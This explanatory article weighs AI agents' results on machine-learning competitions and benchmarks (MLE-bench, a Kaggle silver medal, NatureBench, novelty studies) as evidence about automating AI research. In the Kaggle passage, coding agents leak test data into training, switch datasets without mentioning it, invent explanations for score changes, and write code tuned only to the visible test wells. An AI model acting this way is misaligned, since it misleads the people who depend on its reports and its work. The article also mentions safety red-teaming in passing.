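A medal-awarding contest on predicting underground rock layers around oil and gas wells was a harder test. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, a September 2026 post, Lukyanenko describes how a team using agents finished 93rd out of more than 6,000 teams after three months, placing it in the top 2%. Claude Code and later Codex wrote almost all of Lukyanenko's code, while Lukyanenko chose what to try, often after using another AI tool to find papers.

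The agents made serious mistakes. They let test information leak into training, switched datasets without mentioning it, and invented explanations for changes in the score. Claude also repeatedly wrote code specifically for the three visible test wells, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden wells when it scores an entry. MLE-bench would not penalize this mistake, because agents there submit only predictions. In a live contest, an agent with nobody to correct it could have submitted a program that failed on the hidden data.

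Both guided entries finished near the top in final rankings, which neither CoMind nor Agent K did. These results are good evidence that an expert with agents can compete with the best current entrants, but much weaker evidence about agents alone. An expert who knows which results to distrust can prevent mistakes that would otherwise ruin an entry.

### Rules that limit agents

An agent that does well on archived contests may not be eligible for a live one. Kaggle doesn't prohibit AI assistance, as Yao noted, but hosts set many of the detailed rules, and these vary:

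| Contest or host | Relevant rule |
|---|---|
| ML Marathon, a 2026 contest at the University of Wisconsin | Coding agents are "allowed and expected" |
| The Learning Agency, which runs education contests | Entrants may use automated machine learning tools if they have a suitable licence |
| DrivenData's contest on youth mental health | Entrants may not upload the data to services that keep it, such as ChatGPT |
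| ARC Prize 2026, held on Kaggle | Entries run without internet access, and entrants must publish their code |

ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules* also requires every team to explain its work in a written report, so a good score isn't enough. The Learning Agency gives older products such as Google AutoML as examples of permitted tools, and a language-model agent seems to fit the same description.

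The rule in DrivenData's *Youth Mental Health Narratives* is a bigger obstacle, because an agent normally sends parts of the data to its backbone model as it works. If a company runs that model on its own servers and keeps what it receives, the agent breaks the rule. Entrants may run an open-weight model themselves, but then they can't use the strongest closed models.

ARC Prize restricts the finished entry instead. A person could use Claude or GPT to write the program, but the program can't call either model while Kaggle scores it. An agent that builds good solutions is therefore still useful, but it can't do any of the reasoning during scoring unless its model fits inside the entry.

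## What competition skill shows about frontier AI research

A competition covers only part of the work at a frontier AI laboratory, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers there must also make the decisions that a competition's host makes for the entrants.

| Activity | What an archived competition leaves to the agent | Does it test the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nothing | No, the host has done it |
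| Defining the metric | Nothing | No, the host has done it |
| Gathering data | Cleaning and extending the files supplied | Barely, the host has done most of it |
| Writing and debugging training code | Everything from loading the data to making predictions | Yes |
| Planning compute | Fitting experiments into a day or so, often on one GPU | At small scale |
| Running large distributed jobs | Almost nothing | No |
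| Reading ambiguous results | Judging whether a better validation score is real | At small scale |
| Deciding what to pursue | Choosing which program or idea to work on next | At small scale |

Competition attempts use far less compute than frontier AI research. An attempt at an MLE-bench contest normally gets 24 hours on one A10 GPU. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in the faster A100s) on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which was one part of the safety testing for one family of models. That is about 29,000 times as many hours. Mistakes are also more serious at larger scale. An agent that wastes three hours in a contest can start again, but a bad decision about a large training run can waste weeks and a great deal of money.

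Results are also easier to interpret in a contest. An agent's validation score may be noisy, but it usually estimates what the final test measures. Researchers at AI labs often have to judge from small experiments whether a change will help a much larger model, because they can't afford to try every candidate at full size. Even a clear gain on a benchmark may not mean the model is more useful.

### Why competition skill might carry over

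Chan and colleagues picked their contests to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at frontier laboratories, which they say include preparing large datasets, managing long training runs, and debugging models that perform badly. People who train language models do all of these, and many of the faults they look for, such as mislabelled data or test examples leaked into the training set, also occur in contests.

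The 2024 MLE-bench paper predicted that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark would probably be able to carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. The variety of the contests supports this, because no single method wins medals in contests on whale calls, molecules and student essays alike. But the contests vary much more in subject than in form, since they all require a table of predictions.

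Chan and colleagues concede that their contests supply a clear problem, clean data and a metric. They also call for tests closer to the work of training large language models, which makes up little of MLE-bench. They report that o1-preview won medals in 33.3% of attempts in the category "Training LMs", with a standard error of 8.0 percentage points. That error implies about 35 attempts, or roughly two contests' worth. No model won a medal in the category "Finetuning LLMs". An agent could fail every contest in both categories and still have a very high medal rate overall.

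The age of the contests is another weakness. The 2024 agents won medals in contests that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones, which are closer to how people build models now.

### The 2024 prediction two years later

Agents now solve a large fraction of MLE-bench by any reasonable definition, with medal rates above 70%. It is harder to establish whether the same models can do open-ended work, partly because the phrase "many open-ended tasks" is so vague.

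Two of OpenAI's self-improvement tests of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 resemble small-scale laboratory work. One of them, NanoGPT, measures how much of the original training time an agent can save. The best human solution saves 72.38%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra did substantially better than GPT-5.5.

PostTrainBench Lite covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent has to improve a raw model's results in mathematics, coding or tool use, and the score is

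(trained model − raw model) / (developer's finished model − raw model)

with limits of 0 and 1. Across 12 pairings of a model with a test, Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 at assembling training data and at finishing experiments on time. They could not yet reliably design a complete recipe for different models and goals. When OpenAI let models reason for longer, they sometimes tuned so narrowly to the given test that their results got worse. Kaggle entrants who chase the public leaderboard make much the same mistake.

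Both tests still give the agent a goal and a metric. A job inside OpenAI came closer to ordinary laboratory work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. A researcher gave Sol a loosely specified prompt to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, start training Luna, and check that the training was running properly. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's post-training, so Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

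The Luna job supports the prediction for engineering. It also included choosing hardware and launching a real training run, which competitions hardly test. But people had decided that Luna should exist, what it should be good at, and roughly how to train it.

More recent claims go further. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Human interns usually work on questions chosen by others. Anthropic had already claimed more independence for Claude in June, saying it could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. If this is accurate, AI is already doing much of the work in the last row of the table, which competitions test only at small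 scale.

The prediction has therefore held up fairly well, but this is limited evidence about MLE-bench itself. Models have improved at almost everything since 2024, so a similar prediction based on many other hard tests would also have come true. A more informative test is to give the same agents both kinds of task and see whether the ones that win more medals also do better at research.

### Problems from published science

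*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns 90 papers from *Nature*-family journals into tasks for agents, on subjects including protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. An agent gets the problem and the data but not the paper or its method, and it can't search the web. It has four hours and at most one GPU, and it can submit any number of times and see its score each time.

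The main measure is the agent's relative gap from the published result:

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.80, the agent needs more than 0.88 to surpass it. If the paper reports 0.92, the agent can't surpass it, because even a perfect score of 1 gives a g of only 0.087. This may be why no model surpassed the reported result on any of the five relational reasoning tasks, although most models matched it on three.

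Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models on NatureBench, surpassing the published result on 17.8% of tasks and matching it on 47.8%. The same model had won medals in 70.7% of MLE-bench contests with the AIBuildAI-2 scaffold. Part of the difference is because NatureBench allowed a sixth of the time and used a general-purpose scaffold. NatureBench also sets a higher standard, since a bronze medal on MLE-bench requires only a good placing, not a clear improvement on the best known result.

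Brilliantov and colleagues offer a better comparison because they ran the same scaffolds and models on both benchmarks. They used 40 of the NatureBench tasks, allowed eight hours, and counted the best score in each run:

| Scaffold and model | Medal rate on 30 MLE-bench contests | NatureBench tasks surpassed |
|---|---|---|
| Malena, GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 21.7% |
| Malena, Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| AiScientist, Kimi K3 | 52.2% | 27.1% |
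| MLEvolve, Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| AiScientist, GLM 5.2 | 47.1% | 17.5% |
| MLEvolve, GLM 5.2 | 39.2% | 10.8% |

The two rankings are broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71, though six combinations are too few for a firm conclusion. The exceptions are large. With Kimi K3, AiScientist and MLEvolve won medals about equally often, but AiScientist surpassed more than twice as many published results. A medal rate is only a rough guide to how an agent will do on these scientific problems.

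*NatureBench* also examined how ten of the agents succeeded and failed in 900 runs. The agents matched the published result in 32.2% of runs. In 45.5% of those successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction problem, and in another 17.6% it succeeded mainly by optimising and tuning. Only 8.3% came from an alternative method that the agent worked out from the science. Kaggle-style skill evidently carries over, since a good competitor also recasts a problem as prediction and then tunes the model.

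Choosing the wrong method caused 45.1% of failures, more than any other problem. Too little time or computing power caused another 24.4%, and misunderstanding the task caused only 3.1%.

Knowing the right method doesn't always help. The team separately gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it had fully matched the result on 33. The comparison is rough, because an agent told to follow a paper can't switch to an easier method, but it suggests that carrying out a method within four hours was often as hard as thinking of one.

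NatureBench is no closer to laboratory work than MLE-bench in one important respect, because the papers already supply the question, the data and the metric. An agent that surpasses a paper's result has found a better answer to a question the paper had already posed.

### Whether agents find new approaches

A competition agent might win by repeating what people have already done or by finding something new. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tried to distinguish these two cases on ten MLE-bench contests. They collected every public Kaggle notebook with a valid score, between 877 and 3,747 per contest.

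A language model first summarised each solution so that differences in coding style would not affect its novelty rating. An embedding model then found the most similar human notebooks. Finally, GPT-5 compared the solution with those notebooks and rated its novelty from 0 to 4.

The team tested GPT-5's judgement on a related task, rating how far an agent's attempt departed from its earlier ones. On 300 attempts, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the majority view of three trained people. That is fairly good agreement, but comparing a solution with thousands of human notebooks is harder and depends on the embedding model finding the right notebooks.

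The agents had eight hours and could produce up to ten working solutions per run. These are the average novelty ratings:

| Solutions | Novelty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| AIDE with Qwen3-32B | 0.84 |
| AIRA-dojo with Qwen3-32B | 0.80 |
| Human gold medal level | 0.74 |
| Human silver medal level | 0.52 |
| Human bronze medal level | 0.29 |
| Agents' solutions to a different contest | 2.39 |

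The last row is a check on the method. A solution to the wrong problem should look very different from the human ones, and it does. GPT-5's solutions fall between that level and the human medallists' level, so they were unusual but still relevant.

GPT-5's solutions were about twice as novel as those of gold-level humans, but only 21% of its runs reached medal level. Among the human medallists, more novel solutions tended to earn better medals. For the agents, a comparison between successive attempts measured novelty relative to the agent's own earlier attempts, and found almost no relation between changes in novelty and changes in score.

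Some agents found approaches with no close match in the notebooks. In a contest on diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves, one GPT-5 run reached the maximum novelty rating of 4 on its fourth solution. It kept refining that approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row. This lack of improvement was typical. Bhushan and colleagues found 92 solutions that were among the most novel but had some of the lowest scores. Agents later refined 87% of them, and the median change in score was zero.

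The comparison with people probably exaggerates the agents' originality. Bhushan and colleagues used medallists' notebooks from after each contest ended, when the writers could borrow from everything the community had published. The collection also leaves out code that teams kept private. An agent may look original next to notebooks from years earlier just because it uses a newer pretrained model. The average of 1.42 suggests that even GPT-5 mostly produced variations on known approaches.

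The study also used older agents than the ones that now lead MLE-bench, and AIDE's greedy search makes it less likely to develop an idea that starts badly. Brilliantov and colleagues found that Malena, which uses newer models and has no fixed search rule, often used techniques that were rare among the agents they compared, while still winning many medals. But they measured rarity only against other agents, so this doesn't show that Malena found anything new to people.

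### Ensembling and small gains

Late in a run, Malena turned increasingly to ensembling, which means combining the predictions of several models. Ensembling wins contests because different models make partly different errors, which cancel when one averages them. If each of m models has an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the average has an error variance of

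σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models cuts the variance by 16%. Averaging 150, as in the winning Playground entry that NVIDIA described, would cut it by 19.9%. The other 145 models add about 4 percentage points for 30 times the computing power. This can be worthwhile on a crowded leaderboard, where a tiny gain may decide the medal and nobody has to pay to run the entry afterwards.

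A company that serves a language model to millions of people pays for computing with every answer, so it would rarely use an ensemble, which runs several models for each answer. It can train one model to imitate the ensemble and keep some of the benefit, but researchers learn little from the ensemble about how to build a better model.

Tuning for small gains is much closer to the work done at AI labs. Ten changes that each cut training time by 3% would together cut it by 26%, if their effects combine, and such savings matter more as training runs get more expensive. The records in Parameter Golf came from accumulating small improvements like these.

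Small gains are useful to a laboratory only if they are real and still appear in larger models, and competitions test neither condition well. They rank each submission on a single test set, so a lucky improvement of 0.001 counts as much as a real one, and entrants don't have to repeat the result with a much larger model.
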